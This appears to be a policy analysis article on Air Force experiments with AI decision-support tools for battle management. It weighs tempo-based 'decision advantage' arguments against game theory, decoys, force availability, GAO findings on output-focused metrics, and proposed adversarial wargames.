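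In Las Vegas, an operator with a question could turn around and ask the programmer. A crew in a radar aircraft won't have that option, so training will have to teach them beforehand which problems the tool handles badly. They will also need practice working without it when the data link fails.

The companies received little money for taking part. The July event offered at most $36,000 per company and about $216,000 in total, according to the contracting site Govly. *Air Force Col. John Ohlund Seeking a Few Good Contractors* (Host, 2026) reports that the Air Force has asked for $1 billion for ABMS as a whole in fiscal 2027. Ohlund told Host that the service wanted to start issuing contracts that would give operators more exposure to AI models, and planned to move from prototyping to development and deployment in 2027.

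Buying a technology before it is ready can delay its delivery. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) found this in some programmes on the Pentagon's fast track, which were meant to finish within five years but had started with technologies that needed more time. A planning tool that can't read classified data is similarly immature, though software is easier to change than an aircraft.

### The July 2026 experiment and game theory

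The experiment that Henley reported in September 2026 put a Space Force member in charge of a mixed crew. The scenario included geographic and supply problems. Ohlund said the ambiguous problems would make people weigh trade-offs and act before events forced them to. He said later experiments would continue the focus on game theory.

In a small invented game, a bomber can approach over sea or over land, and the enemy has one mobile missile battery that can cover one of the two routes. The table gives the bomber's chance of getting through.

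| | Battery covers the sea | Battery covers the land |
|---|---|---|
| Bomber flies over sea | 40% | 90% |
| Bomber flies over land | 80% | 30% |

If the latest report puts the battery on land, a tool that ranks plans by their chance of success will recommend the sea route at 90%. That figure holds only if the battery stays on land. An enemy who expects that choice will move the battery to the coast, and the bomber's chance will fall to 40%. If the planner instead chooses each route half the time at random, the bomber gets through 60% of the time wherever the battery goes, which is the highest chance any mix of the two routes can guarantee.

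Software that always gives the same answer to the same problem is therefore a liability if the enemy can predict that answer. The published accounts do not explain how the July tools dealt with this, or whether anybody played the enemy. Maj. Erik Murdock, one of the officers Henley quoted, belongs to an "aggressor" squadron, which plays the enemy in training, but Henley did not say that he played that role in July, and her account includes no results.

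Col. Jonathan McCall of the ABMS team said in *Could Microservices Help the Space Force Make Faster, Better Quality Decisions?* (Host, 2026) that another experiment was due in the autumn of 2026. The Air Force does not appear to have published an account of it.

### Speed compared with whom?

The Air Force conceded in its notice for the July event, which FedOps (2026) reproduced, that its current command systems suit low-intensity conflict but do not address decision advantage over "the pacing challenge", the Pentagon's phrase for China.

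The value of faster planning depends on how soon the enemy moves. Suppose an enemy missile battery moves an hour after it is detected. An unaided crew needs 40 minutes to get an order to an aircraft, which then flies for 30 minutes and arrives ten minutes late. Software that saves 16 minutes of planning gets the aircraft there six minutes early. If the battery stays for two hours, the software isn't needed, because the unaided crew also succeeds. If the enemy notices the faster attacks and starts moving the battery after 45 minutes, an aircraft sent with the software's help still arrives too late, after 54 minutes.

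An enemy can use decoys to make a faster crew waste more missiles. If a third of the reported batteries are decoys, a crew that attacks six times as many reports will hit six times as many decoys, unless it spends some of the saved time checking the reports. The enemy can make decoys more cheaply than the United States can make missiles.

Forces also have to be available. A crew planning six taskings an hour, with four suitable bombers and missions that last five hours, will have assigned every bomber after 40 minutes. The fifth plan, however good, will have to wait more than four hours for an aircraft.

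The Air Force has not publicly reported, for any experiment in the series, how fast the simulated enemy made decisions, how many decoys crews attacked, or whether a faster plan led to a better outcome in the simulated battle.

### Does the faster side win?

The best-known argument for tempo comes from John Boyd, an Air Force fighter pilot who described combat as a repeated cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. A side that completes the cycle faster changes the situation before its opponent can respond, so the opponent's next decision is based on outdated information. Each late response also makes the next one even later.

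The Battle of France is a strong example of this argument. On 13 May 1940, German infantry crossed the Meuse near Sedan ahead of their tanks. The French had the troops and tanks to counterattack, but their commander spent much of the night obtaining and preparing orders. By the time the counterattack began the next morning, German tanks had crossed the river, and they defeated it. With a good plan some hours earlier, the French would have faced infantry without tank support.

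In *Decision-Based Artificial Intelligence and the Strategic Reordering*, Annett applies a similar view to AI, arguing that differences in decision-making capability and speed will be decisive. According to The Washington Times (2026), the company Scale AI has also argued that strategic advantage will come from human-machine teams that speed up decisions. Scale AI sells AI, so it has a commercial interest in this view.

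In *Prediction and Judgment* (2022), Avi Goldfarb and Jon Lindsay argued that as machines make prediction easier, good data and human judgement become more valuable, which gives enemies a reason to attack both. They expected AI to bring uncertainty and organisational friction to war, not quick victories by machines. In *The Pentagon wants ‘decision advantage.’ Is that enough?* (2026), Oliverio asks whether the Pentagon is investing as heavily in human instincts as in networks. Experts in that article, including the urban warfare scholar John Spencer, stress the judgement that leaders need when networks and plans fail.

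Deciding faster also does not always speed up the change a commander wants. INSS's *Decision Advantage in Cognitive Warfare* makes this point about attempts to influence beliefs, which shift at their own rate however quickly a headquarters decides. It treats decision superiority as a matter of quality and timing as well as speed.

In *Army of None* (2018), Paul Scharre compared the risk of escalation between fast automated military systems to the stock market "flash crash" of May 2010, when trading programs reacting to one another helped to send prices down and back up within an hour. Exchanges can halt trading, but no outside authority can pause a war while both sides work out what happened. The DASH tools leave the final decision to people, so this danger is less immediate for them. It would grow if two hurried crews, each relying on its software, approved strikes faster than their governments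 could talk to each other.

The tempo argument is strongest once fighting has begun, against targets that move and attacks that arrive within minutes. Air battle managers do much of their work in such conditions. The argument is weakest in a crisis before the first shot, when a mistaken attack could start the war and an extra hour may do little harm. Even Boyd put great weight on orientation, or understanding the situation correctly, and a crew can use the minutes that software saves for this instead of for making another plan.

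### What the Pentagon counts

In April 2025, GAO found that the Pentagon had no framework for guiding investments in CJADC2, its joint command and control effort, or for tracking progress, about five years after setting up a team to run it. Several combatant commands, the headquarters that run US operations, couldn't explain how their projects contributed to the effort. The organisations running experiments also didn't share their lessons widely, so one could spend time on a problem that another had already solved.

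Officials described successes to GAO mostly in terms of output. U.S. Central Command credited tools from one experiment series with a tenfold increase in the targets it could identify and act on in 24 hours. Officers of the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps said a team had processed 55 targets a day and might reach 5,000 with advanced AI. If each target took five minutes to check, 5,000 would take about 417 hours, or one eight-hour shift for about 52 people. These target counts don't measure how many targets were the right ones, or whether hitting them changed the course of the fighting.

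One example in the same report is closer to a measure of quality. Planners at Central Command used to collect operational and logistics information separately and combine it in documents and slides. After the Pentagon linked two data systems, the planners could see immediately whether supplies would support a proposed course of action, and change it if they would not.

GAO recommended a framework for measuring progress, a way to share lessons and a plan for problems such as classification. The Pentagon agreed fully with the last two and partly with the first, saying that its process for managing related investments could serve that purpose. GAO still listed all three as open in early 2026. In August, GAO found a related problem in the Army. The Army plans to give its new command system to 11 divisions and four corps by the end of fiscal 2032 but has not identified which units will get it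 in which year, ExecutiveGov reported. Even a complete schedule would track only installations, not whether the system is better than an enemy's.

### Contests against a thinking opponent

To test for decision advantage, the Air Force could have two sides fight the same simulated battle many times. Blue would have the tools in half the runs, and Red could move its missiles, plant decoys and cut data links. Both sides would have limited aircraft and weapons. Assessors would record whether the supply ship survived, how many aircraft each side lost and whether civilians died, and would ignore the number of plans.

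Red would also have to learn between contests. A tool that helps Blue win the first ten may no longer help by the fiftieth, once Red has worked out what the tool tends to recommend. The organisers should therefore publish early and late results separately.

The main difficulty is the number of contests needed. If the tool raised Blue's share of wins from 50% to 80%, about 40 contests with it and 40 without would probably reveal the gain. Detecting a rise to 65% would take about 170 of each. Human crews could hardly play 340 contests, but AI could play most of them and people could play enough to check the results.

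The Air Force is already interested in the necessary software. *How AI Will Change the Way the Air Force Does Wargames* (Losey, 2026) reports that in November 2025 the service asked companies for wargames in which AI agents represent every entity and play against each other or against people. Eliahu Niewood, who directs the department's studies and analysis, said a year later that it would use AI for both sides. He cautioned that the service doesn't really know how to build the fog of war into its games, and that adversaries may think differently. If they do, an AI opponent that reasons like an American officer would be a poor test.

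Some contests should also give Red tools of its own. The percentages below are invented and show how often Blue wins.

| | Red unaided | Red with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Blue unaided | 50% | 30% |
| Blue with AI | 70% | 50% |

Given these results, Blue would be right to buy the tool, because without it Blue would lose most battles against a Red that had one. But the tool would give Blue an advantage only over an opponent without AI. If both sides had such a tool, Blue would win half the time, as it did when neither side had one.
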